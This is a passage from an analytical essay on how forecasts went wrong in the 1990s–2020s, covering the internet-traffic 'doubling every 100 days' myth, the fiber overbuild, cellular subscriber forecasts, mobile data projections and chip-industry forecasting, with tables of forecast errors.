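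When UUNET's executives talked about doubling every four months or so, they mostly meant the capacity of their own network rather than internet traffic, as O'Dell (2000) explained in *The future of the Internet*, a talk at Stanford in May 2000. UUNET measured capacity by multiplying the speed of each link by its length, in units of one mile of an OC-12 line (622 megabits per second). The slides from the talk, reproduced in Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, show 5,281 of these units in mid-1997, 38,485 in mid-1998 and 268,794 in mid-1999. That is about sevenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 130 days, so the claim was not far off as a description of one company's construction.

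O'Dell thought traffic was growing more slowly than that. In a November 2000 email archived by the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG, 2000), he wrote that UUNET had to double its capacity about every four months to handle traffic that doubled every year. He reasoned that any computer might suddenly connect to any other, so the network needed plenty of spare capacity on many routes at once.

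This argument has some merit, but it can't justify eightfold growth in capacity for long. At those rates, the network would have 64 times as much capacity for each unit of traffic after three years. It could use this only if traffic travelled much farther, but traffic was tending to travel shorter distances. An article quoted on a Columbia University page of internet statistics cites UUNET's own report that 30% of US traffic between 1997 and 1999 never left its metropolitan area. Most of the extra capacity would therefore have gone unused.

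It is still unclear how the press came to apply one company's capacity figure to the whole internet's traffic. Odlyzko, in another *off-topic* email, described a 1998 conference at which Bob Lucky, an industry insider, asked the UUNET executive John Sidgmore about traffic. Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seemed to notice the difference. UUNET was also to blame. Its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post in September 2000 that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years, and people familiar with the company told Dreazen that it routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied deliberately misleading anyone.

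### How fast traffic grew

Until the end of 1994, the US government's National Science Foundation paid for the main internet backbone and published data on its traffic. Private companies then took over and mostly kept their figures secret. Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T, Kerry Coffman, estimated traffic from the data they could find. In their October 1998 paper, *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, they estimated that traffic was growing about 100% a year. Odlyzko later extended their estimates to 2002.

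| December of | US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | Average growth a year since the row above, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.1 times |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 1.9 times |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6 times |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2.2 times |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.0 times |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.0 times |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1 times |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 2.0 times |
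| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 2.0 times |

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days was true for about two years, but it was already out of date when the Commerce Department published it. Traffic grew about 90-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, which is close to that rate, as web browsers and flat-rate pricing turned the internet from an academic tool into a consumer service.

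The figures up to 1994 are measurements, but the later ones are extrapolations from limited evidence. By "doubling", Coffman and Odlyzko meant growth of anything from 70% to 150% a year. The investment bank J.P. Morgan and the consultancy McKinsey also estimated about 100%, although they relied partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's work. The consultancy RHK estimated 200%. All these estimates are far below the 1,155% a year that doubling every 100 days requires.

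Some individual networks published complete records, which provide firmer evidence. On the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic grew 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. Over the whole period, traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so the link was about a fifth as full at the end as at the start.

Some engineers told Odlyzko that a lack of equipment had contributed to the 1997 slowdown in traffic growth. If the network was too full to carry more traffic, recorded traffic would understate demand. But the Swiss link was badly congested in late 1998, and when SWITCH tripled its capacity that December, traffic surged only briefly before returning to its usual growth rate.

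Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, found a similar result at JANET, the British academic network. When JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, it described brisk use of the new link in a press release as evidence of "suppressed demand". Daily records show that traffic from the United States rose from about 270 to 320 gigabytes per weekday, while use of the link fell from about 58% of capacity to 34%. The old capacity had held back some traffic, but much less than the press release implied.

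### The size of the error

A doubling every 100 days means 3.65 doublings a year, and 2^3.65 is about 12.55. A planner who believed in that rate would have gone wrong very quickly:

| Years ahead | Growth if traffic doubles every 100 days | Growth if traffic doubles every year | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 times | 2 times | 6.3 |
| 2 | 158 times | 4 times | 39 |
| 3 | 1,980 times | 8 times | 247 |

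The three-year forecast had a log error of 5.5, or 1.8 a year, compared with about 0.03 a year for NERC's 1977 forecast. Even if traffic had tripled every year, as RHK thought, the forecast would have been more than 70 times too high.

Anyone could have used a short calculation to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko started from the 15 terabytes a month that the backbone carried at the end of 1994 and applied that growth rate until the end of 2000. Traffic would then have averaged 1.5 megabits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. The internet had fewer users than that, and most of them connected for less than an hour a day through modems with a top speed of 28 kilobits per second.

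The claim amounts to a naive forecast based on an unlucky choice of period. At the start of 1997, a planner who assumed that recent growth would continue would have forecast roughly tenfold growth a year based on the previous two years, but only a little over threefold based on the previous six. It would have been hard to tell then which forecast was better. By the end of 1998, traffic had roughly doubled in each of two successive years, and Coffman and Odlyzko had published their correction. Crowe and Boyne made their statements nearly two years later, so they had much less excuse than someone who made the same forecast in early 1997.

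Coffman and Odlyzko also extrapolated, but from the slower growth rate. In 1998 they predicted that US data traffic would overtake voice around 2002. At the end of 2000, networks carried 53,000 terabytes of voice a month and between 29,000 and 49,000 terabytes of data of all kinds. Internet traffic doubled again in 2001, so data probably overtook voice that year or the next.

O'Dell planned for UUNET to grow faster than his own reasoning required. He told the Stanford audience that the network had grown a million-fold in six years, and that he assumed it would have to grow by a million to ten million times in the next five. A million-fold increase in five years is nearly sixteenfold a year, twice the rate he later said was needed if traffic doubled yearly. He said his job was to have the capacity ready, and that it was "the job of the sales people to make sure we need it".

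### What network engineers knew

In 2010 Odlyzko asked the members of NANOG what they had believed during the boom. His summary of the replies, also headed *off-topic*, divides them roughly by experience. Those who had joined the industry late or worked for small internet providers tended to take the 100-day claim seriously, since some had seen similar growth. One remembered traffic at his company rising 1,000-fold in two years. Engineers who had worked on large networks since the early 1990s were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They couldn't see UUNET's records, but they could watch the traffic it exchanged with their networks, and suppliers told them how much equipment it was buying. Bush (2010), in *off-topic*, wrote that most of them remembered traffic doubling every nine months or a year, with capacity growing far faster.

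These are recollections from a decade later, by people who chose to reply, and the bubble's collapse may have led them to remember being more skeptical than they were. But Coffman and Odlyzko's work shows that evidence for the lower rate was available at the time, and the engineers' reasons for keeping quiet are believable. Several said they didn't want to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. At Genuity, a smaller backbone operator, senior managers decided against correcting the claim in public because customers might conclude that the company was losing market share. Secrecy also made the claim hard for outsiders to check. In 2001, a researcher at CAIDA, an internet measurement center, complained that true growth figures had taken five years to emerge because providers would not release their data.

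The claim was also useful inside companies. In the mid-1990s, when it was true, it pushed equipment makers and local telephone companies to work faster. Later it helped managers win budgets, because expansion plans get little scrutiny when traffic seems to be exploding. At the end of 2000, managers of AT&T's internet service were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Odlyzko persuaded them that it was only about doubling, and was surprised that many of them seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the correction meant that they were gaining market share rather than losing it. But they had believed in the boom, and saying that they were falling behind had helped them get money from head office.

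One of Odlyzko's informants told him that before 1995, engineers at a large internet provider routinely doubled the marketing department's forecasts. At the peak of the bubble, the marketers instead demanded that the engineers plan for double the capacity the engineers thought necessary. Odlyzko was still trying to confirm this account when he reported it. If it is right, the company was correcting for earlier forecasts that were too low just when its forecasts had become too high, much as the American Public Power Association did in 1960.

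Another engineer told a similar story about the US business of the British carrier Cable & Wireless, in the thread where Lee (2010), in *off-topic*, suggested that a 70% jump in traffic in early 1997 had started the 100-day legend. In November 2000, the US business finished rebuilding a backbone it had bought from the phone company MCI, making it four times as large as the original. Soon afterwards, its marketing staff forecast a need for a network ten times the size of the rebuilt one. The US business later went bankrupt.

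The industry had reason to distrust low forecasts. Coffman and Odlyzko noted that demand for bandwidth had repeatedly surprised telecom companies in the 1990s, partly because data traffic, though growing faster, had long been too small to noticeably affect the total. They also found an older forecast that appears to have been right. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, but forecasters around 1970 expected growth in data traffic to slow to 25–30% a year. Telecom companies were less successful with services that nobody had bought yet. They promoted video telephones several times over four decades and found few customers.

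### Global Crossing's better forecast

Global Crossing failed even though its demand forecast was roughly right. It built the first transatlantic cable not owned by a consortium of established telephone companies, and it planned to sell capacity to newcomers whom those companies would otherwise overcharge. Its business plan assumed demand would about double every year. Odlyzko (2023) wrote in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that he learned of this assumption when lawyers consulted him during the lawsuits that followed the crash.

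Global Crossing misjudged supply. It expected rivals to have trouble getting undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits, but they got them, and many were encouraged by the belief in much faster traffic growth. Global Crossing also expanded into fiber networks on land, where it faced even more competitors. Odlyzko considers this expansion a major contributor to the company's failure. Accounting abuses came later, as competition increased.

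A carrier could forecast demand correctly and still lose revenue, because prices were falling. Dreazen reported that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years before his article. A carrier whose traffic doubled while its prices fell 65% would have earned 30% less each year (2 × 0.35 = 0.7). Global Crossing seems to have done better than that, since Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* says its legitimate data revenue was still growing, but it still filed for bankruptcy in early 2002.

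Investors could have noticed the conflict between Global Crossing's figure of twofold growth and WorldCom's figure of tenfold growth, which Odlyzko (2008) called a warning sign in *Technology manias*. The only person he found who had mentioned it in print at the time was the technology writer George Gilder, who drew the wrong conclusion.

### The unused fiber

By June 2001, companies had spent $35 billion over two years laying 100 million miles of optical fiber around the world, but only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Dreazen gave a US figure of 2.7% in 2002, citing the research firm Telegeography.

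These percentages somewhat exaggerate the planning error. To avoid digging again, carriers commonly buried four conduits and pulled fiber through only one, and they presumably included spare fiber for the same reason. Growth rates are more informative. Odlyzko estimated that the number of fiber miles on US long-distance routes grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, equipment that sends many colors of light through one fiber multiplied the capacity of each fiber by about 100, so total potential capacity rose about 500-fold.

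Demand rose only about fourfold, because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it used about 10% of US long-distance bandwidth. Voice calls used 45% and were growing 10% a year, and companies' private data lines used the other 45% and were growing 40% a year. With the internet doubling annually, total demand after four years would be:

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ ≈ 4.0 times the starting level

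If internet traffic had instead grown tenfold a year, total network traffic would have risen about 1,000-fold, and the new capacity would have been too small. Odlyzko says the industry also mistakenly applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network, which would give a 10,000-fold rise.

Fivefold growth in fiber would have roughly matched fourfold growth in demand if each fiber had still carried only as much as in 1997. The glut came mostly from better equipment, which let each fiber carry more, so the companies that laid cable had underestimated technical progress as well as overestimated demand. But the two errors were connected, because the expected growth in traffic had attracted investment in developing that equipment.

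Not everyone agreed at the time that there was a glut. *Is too much fiber not enough* (Hardy, May 2002) reported that equipment manufacturers and their trade association were predicting a shortage soon. Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms* cited analysts who said that most long-haul routes between major US cities were filling up. They may have been right about the equipment already switched on, but there was no shortage of fiber. The busiest internet route in mid-2002, between New York and Washington, had a capacity of about 140 gigabits per second, while the best equipment could send 800 through a single fiber. The shortage was in local connections to homes and offices. Executives interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton said that everyone had built long-distance routes because local networks cost more.

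WorldCom, Global Crossing, 360networks, XO and many smaller carriers went bankrupt. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value. Odlyzko estimated that companies invested about $150 billion in the US telecom bubble and wasted about $100 billion of it on long-haul fiber. The $100 billion figure is only a rough guide, because he gave no breakdown and it is hard to reconcile with the $35 billion reported for two years of building worldwide. The industry's revenue from customers kept growing, but orders to its suppliers collapsed, which contributed to the chip slump of 2001.

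The overbuilding had other causes besides the 100-day claim. In his congressional testimony *Global Crossing's Bankruptcy*, investment analyst Scott Cleland blamed government telecom policy for encouraging unrealistic expectations (Cleland, 2002). Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that nobody had forced the companies to build so many redundant networks. Global Crossing's own plan shows that a company could build without believing the claim. But the claim made it easier for a dozen companies to raise money for the same routes. Each expected to fill its network, which would have required most of the market.

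In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko thought that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling. If 2.7% of fiber was in use at the start, traffic that doubled every year would have filled the rest in a little over five years. At 40% growth a year, the low estimate for 2003 that the internet pioneer Vint Cerf gave Dreazen, filling it would have taken nearly eleven years. Both figures assume that each fiber carried no more traffic than in 2002. With better equipment, the fiber would have taken longer to fill.

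The usual estimate is that demand took at least a decade to use up the capacity, but nobody has published a full account. In 2023, Odlyzko had the impression from talking to people in the industry that carriers never switched on much of the fiber from around 2000, because better fiber came on the market first. In at least some cases, they pulled the new fiber through conduits that had been empty since the boom.

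## How far off were forecasts for mobile phones and mobile data?

Mobile phone forecasts were too low. In the late 1990s, mobile operators were signing up customers years earlier than forecast, while internet backbone companies were building for traffic that did not arrive. The best-known example is a forecast from the early 1980s that the United States would have 900,000 cellular subscribers by 2000, when the actual number was about 109 million.

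### Who forecast 900,000?

Nobody seems to have published the original forecast, and accounts of its origin differ. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors, wrote in the mid-1990s that Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had made it about a decade earlier. The historian Sheldon Hochheiser wrote in IEEE-USA InSight that the consultancy McKinsey made it for AT&T in 1983. Shorter retellings, such as WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* and the World Bank's *one cell phone for every two humans*, date McKinsey's work to 1980. By another account, the cable entrepreneur Craig McCaw read the figure in an AT&T document in 1981, which would rule out 1983.

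Two other sources support AT&T's involvement without naming McKinsey. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, wrote that around the time of its breakup in January 1984, AT&T predicted about 1 million subscribers for 1999. *Wayne Perry* (Windley, 2004) contains notes on a talk in which a board member of AT&T Wireless recalled that AT&T had expected up to 1 million by 2000.

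AT&T therefore seems to have had a forecast of 0.9 to 1 million in the early 1980s. McKinsey may well have written it, since a company can commission a forecast and then use it as its own. The claim that McKinsey also said the technology wasn't worth pursuing is weaker, because it appears in WatersTechnology's version but not in the older accounts. Motorola's 1980 figure was lower, at 207,399 phones, but it covers only ten cities, so it can't be judged against a national total.

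Sources also differ on the actual number for 2000, giving either 97 million or 109 million. The lower figure is probably a mid-year count, because the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* put the number at 86 million at the end of 1999 and above 100 million during 2000.

Measured against 109 million, the cellular forecast has a ratio of 0.008 and a log error of −4.8. If the forecast dates from 1983, the error averages −0.28 a year over 17 years. By comparison, the electric utilities' 1977 forecast was off by about 0.03 a year, and the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was off by 1.8 a year. The cellular forecast's total error is so large partly because it compounded over 17 years.

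AT&T also had evidence for a higher number. From 1979, its Illinois subsidiary ran a trial in Chicago with about 2,000 customers. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* says the results led to a conventional estimate that 2% of the population would eventually subscribe. Nationally, that would have been nearly 5 million people, about five times the famous forecast. The estimate had no date attached, and the country passed 2% in about 1990.

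### Why AT&T gave up its licenses

AT&T gave up its cellular business for reasons that are not entirely clear. In *Breaking Ma Bell*, Gregson reported three explanations from within the industry. AT&T may have believed the low forecasts (the usual story), it may have conceded cellular to strengthen its position in other markets, or it may have wanted to keep the business but assumed that the government would refuse.

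The settlement that broke up AT&T did not mention cellular. Michael Altschul, who worked on the government's side of the case, recalled that when a reporter asked about it at the press conference, AT&T's executives conferred and then answered that cellular would go to the local Bell companies. Davis instead says the Bell companies got cellular because it counted as a local telephone service, and they were taking over all of those.

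Charles Kennedy, one of AT&T's lawyers in the case, told Gregson that the company was "very casual about the cellular business". This supports the usual story, although he said it long after it was known how cellular had turned out. But AT&T had repeatedly asked regulators for mobile spectrum since the 1940s, and in 1979 it offered to build systems covering 70 cities within five years. It also stayed in the business as a manufacturer, and by the late 1980s it had supplied more than 30% of the cellular systems in the United States.

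McCaw reportedly drew the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. Licenses were so cheap that they looked worth buying even with only 900,000 subscribers, so he bought as many as he could. AT&T paid $11.5 billion for his company in 1994.

### Other early forecasts in the United States

AT&T was not unusually pessimistic. RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008) reports that in early 1984 Donald Porter, the marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, predicted more than 2 million US subscribers by the end of the century, which seemed boastful at the time. In *Mobile phones* (Fortune, 1984), Leinster expected nearly a million subscribers by 1990 even if the cost of subscribing did not fall, and thought it probably would. Leinster's figure was therefore a low case, but the actual number in 1990 was still about five times as high.

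When the cellular industry turned ten in 1993, people in it joked about the early forecasts while publishing new ones that were again much too low, according to RCR Wireless' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN'T* (1999). One was for 25 million subscribers by 1997, but Anderson (1995), in *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry*, told Congress that the country had passed that number by February 1995. Another was that 13% to 19% of people in the biggest cities would subscribe by 2004, but 16% of all Americans already did by the end of 1996.

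Later forecasts came closer. In the early 1990s the telephone company GTE expected about 40 million subscribers by the end of the decade (Tech Monitor). In 1995 the consultancy EMCI predicted 80 million users in 2000, including users of PCS, a newer digital service (RCR Wireless, *60 MILLION PLUS PEOPLE WILL SUBSCRIBE TO CELLULAR BY 2000, EMCI PREDICTS*).

| Forecast | US subscribers forecast | Actual | Log error | Log error per year |
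|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T or McKinsey, about 1983, for 2000 | 0.9 million | 109 million | −4.8 | −0.28 |
| Telephone and Data Systems, 1984, for 2000 | 2 million | 109 million | −4.0 | −0.24 |
| Fortune, 1984, for 1990 | 1 million | 5.3 million | −1.7 | −0.28 |
| GTE, early 1990s, for 2000 | 40 million | 109 million | −1.0 | about −0.11 |
| EMCI, 1995, for 2000 | 80 million | 109 million | −0.3 | −0.06 |

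Early forecasts of the number of first customers were roughly right. A survey of 27 cellular systems, reproduced by Davis, found that they had 14% more subscribers than forecast after six months. In the ten markets ranked 11th to 20th by size, the number was slightly below the forecast. Los Angeles had nearly twice as many subscribers as initially estimated after six months, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The 14% error after six months is too small to explain the 99% error after 17 years. Forecasters had assumed that the market was small and consisted mainly of business people in cars, and that sales would level off once those people had phones. In 1988, 71% of new cellular phones in the United States went to business users, according to Sheth and Sisodia. By 1994, personal users slightly outnumbered business users.

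Limited capacity also kept sales below demand. Regulators had cut the spectrum planned for cellular telephone service from 64 megahertz in 1970 to 40 in 1982. Hausman reported severe capacity problems in Los Angeles and New York in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and said demand was considerably greater than any forecast he had seen from cellular companies or equipment makers. The subscriber counts therefore understate demand in those years, and the forecasts were even further below actual demand than the table shows.

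### Kelly's forecasts from the trade press

Forecasters outside the United States also underestimated demand. The telecom journalist Corner (2013) recalled that Telecom Australia did so for several years running after launching cellular service in 1987. Tim Kelly, head of operations analysis at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), collected more systematic evidence in 1996. His first table compares forecasts from 1991 and 1992 with what had happened by the time he wrote.

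| Forecaster | Forecast, 1991–92 | Outcome by 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS Strategic Decisions | 1.9 million users of GSM, the European digital standard, in Europe by 1995 | More than 7 million by mid-1995 |
| EMCI | 11.5 million cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000 | More than 19 million by mid-1995 |
| ETCO | 16 million in Europe by 2000 | More than 19 million by mid-1995 |
| PA Consulting | 20 million in Europe by 2000 | More than 19 million by mid-1995 |
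| Motorola | 100 million worldwide by 2000 | Probably more than 75 million by the end of 1995 |
| Economic Services | Growth of 15% a year | 48.8% a year worldwide, 1991–95 |

Most of these forecasters were consultants. The exception was Motorola, which made phones and network equipment and had to plan factories for them. Kelly adapted the table, a collection of mistaken forecasts, from an OECD report.

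His second table is better evidence because he published it before anyone knew the outcome. It lists five forecasts from 1995 for the number of subscribers worldwide in 2000. The ITU later counted about 740 million.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2000 | Growth assumed, a year | Forecast ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 million | 24.0% | 0.27 | −1.31 |
| MTA-EMCI (excluding PCS) | 246 million | 28.3% | 0.33 | −1.10 |
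| ITU | 260 million | 29.5% | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| AT&T | 300 million | 32.7% | 0.41 | −0.90 |
| Ericsson | 350 million | 36.1% | 0.47 | −0.75 |

All five forecasts were too low by at least half. According to the ITU's *The Global Mobile Cellular Revolution*, the world had more than 300 million subscribers by the end of 1998, so four of the five forecasts had been exceeded two years before their target date. The comparison is a little unfair to MTA-EMCI because the actual figure includes PCS, but no plausible adjustment would make its forecast accurate.

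Extending the 1991–95 growth rate would have beaten every forecast. Starting from just under 80 million subscribers, it gives about 580 million in 2000, a log error of −0.24. The forecasters all expected growth to slow sharply, but it sped up slightly, to about 56% a year. Their forecasts did beat the other simple benchmark, "no change", which would have given a log error of −2.2.

Since the early 1990s, Motorola had doubled its forecast for 2000. This cut its total log error from −2.0 to −1.3, but the error per year of the forecast stayed at roughly −0.25. The company had adjusted for the growth it had missed without changing its view of future growth. The ITU's own forecast shows this pattern even more clearly. Kelly knew that past forecasts had been far too low, and his paper told other forecasters to learn from their mistakes, but the ITU still expected much slower growth than in the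 previous four years.

Worldwide forecasts from 1995 were much less accurate than EMCI's US forecast from the same year. The United States was already a fairly mature market by then, and most of the unexpected growth came from other countries. China, for example, had 2.6 million subscribers in mid-1995 and 250 million by early 2004.

### Why growth sped up again

Kelly's main explanation was a second surge in growth from early 1993, which made forecasts published two years earlier "hopelessly out of date". The surge came at different times in different countries, but he found it almost everywhere.

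New standards helped mobile markets grow. Germany and Italy had each begun with a home-grown analogue system that few other countries adopted, so manufacturers could not make phones for it in large numbers. Both markets grew quickly only after operators switched to standards that other countries shared. Digital networks also fitted more calls into the same spectrum. But Kelly warned against assuming that better technology would always replace the old, because countries that already had many users on a good analogue system, such as Australia and Britain, might be slow to change.

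Competition lowered prices and created new kinds of customers. In Japan, the telephone company NTT separated its mobile business, DoCoMo, in 1992–93. The handset market opened in 1994, and new operators entered in 1995. Cellular subscribers then grew 87% in a year, to just over 8 million. In the Philippines, a monthly mobile charge with 20 minutes of calls cost less than half as much as a fixed telephone line.

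Price cuts probably explain less of the growth than they seem to, at least in the United States. Hausman studied the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993 and estimated that a 10% price cut increased the number of subscribers by about 5%. With price, income, population and commuting time held constant, the number still rose 3.4-fold over the four years. The average monthly bill fell from $197 in 1985 to about $70 a decade later. By Hausman's estimate, that would have raised the number of subscribers by about 70%, but it rose roughly 60-fold. His estimate may not apply to price cuts that attract a new group of customers, such as teenagers, and bills also fell because newer customers made fewer calls. Even so, a forecaster who had known the future price of a call would have missed most of the growth.

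Some forecasters may also have assumed that mobile phones could grow only by taking customers from fixed lines. This looked true in the Nordic countries until 1992. New fixed connections there fell from 378,000 a year in 1988 to 125,000 in 1992, while new mobile subscriptions rose from 161,000 to 249,000, but after 1992 both grew.

### Third-generation licenses

By 2000 people in the industry had learned to expect demand to exceed forecasts, and forecasts started to be too high. Handset makers were among the first to discover this. Phone sales grew 46% in 2000, to 412.7 million, according to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*. Late that year Nokia expected phone sales of about 550 million in 2001, but they fell slightly, to about 400 million, so its forecast had a log error of +0.32 after one year.

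Forecasts were further off for mobile data. In a 1994 book quoted by Elon University, Bill Eager wrote that US revenue from wireless data could approach $10 billion a year by 2000. That would have been nearly a quarter of the $44 billion that US wireless carriers took in from all services, almost all of it from voice calls. In 2001 the industry was still waiting for the "hockey stick", a sudden surge in data use.

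At the height of the telecom boom, European governments auctioned spectrum for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which could carry data much faster than earlier ones. In April 2000 the British government sold operators five licenses for £22.5 billion, and in August the German government sold six for about €50 billion. The White House's economists argued that the United States urgently needed to make 3G spectrum available too.

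The British total shows roughly how much extra profit the bidders needed. The licenses ran for about 20 years. At a 10% cost of capital, an operator has to earn about 11.7% of the price each year to recover it over that time:

£22.5 billion × 0.117 ≈ £2.6 billion a year

That is about £45 a year for every person in Britain, before the operators paid for any network equipment. The money had to come from profit, so the expected increase in revenue must have been several times larger.

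Bids are an imperfect measure of expected demand, however. Existing operators bid partly to protect their voice business, because they feared losing customers if they had no 3G license. New entrants had no such business to protect, and they did badly. In Germany, Mobilcom and a joint venture between Telefónica and Sonera each paid more than €8 billion for a license, and neither established a lasting 3G network.

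The forecasters were mostly wrong about timing. Customers did eventually pay for mobile data, but large numbers started only after 2007, when phones that made it useful had appeared. For a company that had borrowed to buy a license in 2000, a seven-year delay was almost as bad as no demand. Some forecasts from the period have no date, so they can't be scored even on timing. For example, at the talk Windley attended in 2004, Perry cited DoCoMo's prediction of 500% penetration, or five mobile connections per person.

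### Traffic after the iPhone

Carriers then underestimated the smartphone. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, with AT&T as its only US carrier. AT&T said that data traffic on its mobile network grew 8,000% between 2007 and 2010. Customers in New York and San Francisco complained of dropped calls, and in 2010 the company stopped selling unlimited data plans to new smartphone customers. AT&T gave the 8,000% figure in 2011 while asking regulators to let it buy T-Mobile USA to relieve its capacity shortage, so it had a reason to make the problem sound serious. But the ITU also reported in 2011 that worldwide mobile traffic in 2010 had been more than five times as high as some of the estimates it had published a few years earlier.

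The next forecasts were too high. Every February, Cisco, which sells network equipment, published a five-year forecast of worldwide mobile data traffic and an estimate of traffic in the year just ended, so its forecasts can be compared with its own later estimates. Both are in exabytes (billions of gigabytes) a month.

| Forecast made | For | Forecast | Cisco's later estimate | Forecast ratio | Log error |
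|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2014 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.44 | +0.36 |
| 2011 | 2015 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.70 | +0.53 |
| 2012 | 2016 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 1.50 | +0.41 |
| 2013 | 2017 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 0.97 | −0.03 |

Cisco later raised its estimate for 2015 to 4.4, which would reduce that year's ratio to about 1.4. Either way, the first three forecasts were 40% to 70% too high, and the fourth was almost exactly right. After three years of slower growth than it expected, Cisco had cut its assumed growth rate from 108% a year to 66%.

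These errors are much smaller than those in the subscriber forecasts. Cisco also did better than the naive benchmark, which assumes that traffic would keep growing at its 2009 rate of 160% a year. At that rate, traffic would have reached nearly 11 exabytes a month in 2014, more than four times the actual figure. Cisco was right that growth would slow, though it slowed more than Cisco expected. Forecasters who expected subscriber growth to slow in 1995 had been wrong altogether.

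Ericsson, which makes mobile network equipment, has also come fairly close. In June 2019 it forecast 131 exabytes a month for the end of 2024. That was 9% above the actual figure of roughly 120 without home broadband delivered over mobile networks, and 18% below the figure of roughly 160 with it.

In 2015 the ITU published estimates of mobile traffic to help governments decide how much spectrum mobile services would need. It estimated 62 exabytes a month in 2020, close to Ericsson's measurement of just under 60, and about 5,000 in 2030. The 2030 estimate will almost certainly be far too high. Traffic was about 170 exabytes a month in early 2025 and growing by just under 20% a year, and it would have to grow by at least 80% a year to reach the ITU's figure.

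## How well did chipmakers' forecasts and factory plans hold up before the AI boom?

Chipmakers supplied both the internet boom and the mobile boom, but they saw demand only through their customers. Jewell (2013), in *Prediction is very difficult, especially about the future*, explained that chip companies depend on electronics companies, which depend on what consumers, businesses and governments buy, with distributors and stocks of chips at every stage. The industry's forecasts have been badly wrong in both directions. Its forecast for 2001 was 79% too high after only a year, and every published forecast Jewell later collected for 2021 was too low.

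### How a chipmaker plans a factory

A planner at a chip company starts with customers' forecasts and orders, and compares them with the company's stock of finished chips and its factory capacity. Orders are a poor guide to demand because customers hold stocks too. Suppose a phone maker uses 100 chips a month, one per phone, and keeps two months' supply. If its sales forecast rises to 120 phones a month, it wants 240 chips in stock instead of 200, so it orders 160 that month, 120 to use and 40 to store. When the forecast returns to 100, the phone maker uses up the extra stock and orders only 60. Orders to the chipmaker rise by 60% and then fall by more than 60%, although the phone sales forecast rose only 20% and then fell back. Double ordering during a shortage makes the swings larger.

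Most of a chip factory's cost is fixed. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion a year to own and can make 100 million chips a year, each needing $2 of materials. A chip costs $12 if the factory is full, but almost $19 if it runs at 60% of capacity. A company therefore needs to be fairly sure of its customers before it builds. After that, it loses less by selling chips at $5 than by closing the factory, so it has little reason to cut production when prices fall.

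Planners also have to look further ahead than their customers do, because fabs have such long lead times. A company that starts building a fab when orders peak will sell most of that fab's chips three to five years later.

### How WSTS makes its forecast

The best-known forecast of chip sales comes from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a body to which chipmakers report their revenue. According to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*, each member company submits a four-year market forecast, and WSTS combines these forecasts statistically. The members' marketing experts then meet, every May and November, to review and adjust the result and reach a consensus.

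The experts know about their companies' orders, contracts and new products, so the forecast uses information that outsiders lack. But they rely on customers who may all be making the same mistake, and a consensus tends to leave out the most unusual views. It is also a market forecast, agreed on by marketing staff who do not necessarily approve factories.

WSTS says its forecasts are "constantly in the top ranks" for accuracy and for spotting trend changes early, but it gives no scores. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chipmakers, has often published WSTS forecasts as its own, so agreement between the two is not always independent evidence.

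### The forecast for 2001

Chip sales grew 37% in 2000, to a record $204 billion. According to Semiconductor Digest's *2000 was a banner year for the semiconductor industry, SIA reports*, sales of flash memory rose 133%, mainly because of mobile phones, and sales of programmable logic chips rose 88% because of communications equipment. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) had recently raised its forecast for 2000, so it had reason to think its earlier forecast had been too cautious. DQ Week's *SIA forecasts boom in chip market in 2001* (2000) reported that the SIA now expected sales of $249 billion in 2001, a rise of 22%, and $319 billion in 2003.

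The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) still called the outlook strong when it released its sales figures for November 2000, according to Semiconductor Digest. By February 2001 it had abandoned its forecast of 22% growth because customers had too many chips in stock, and the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that growth could slip to 10%. The association kept revising its forecasts for the next two years.

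| SIA forecast made in | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2000 | +22% | – | – | – |
| February 2001 | could slip to +10% | – | – | – |
| June 2001 | −14% | +20.5% | +25% | about +7% |
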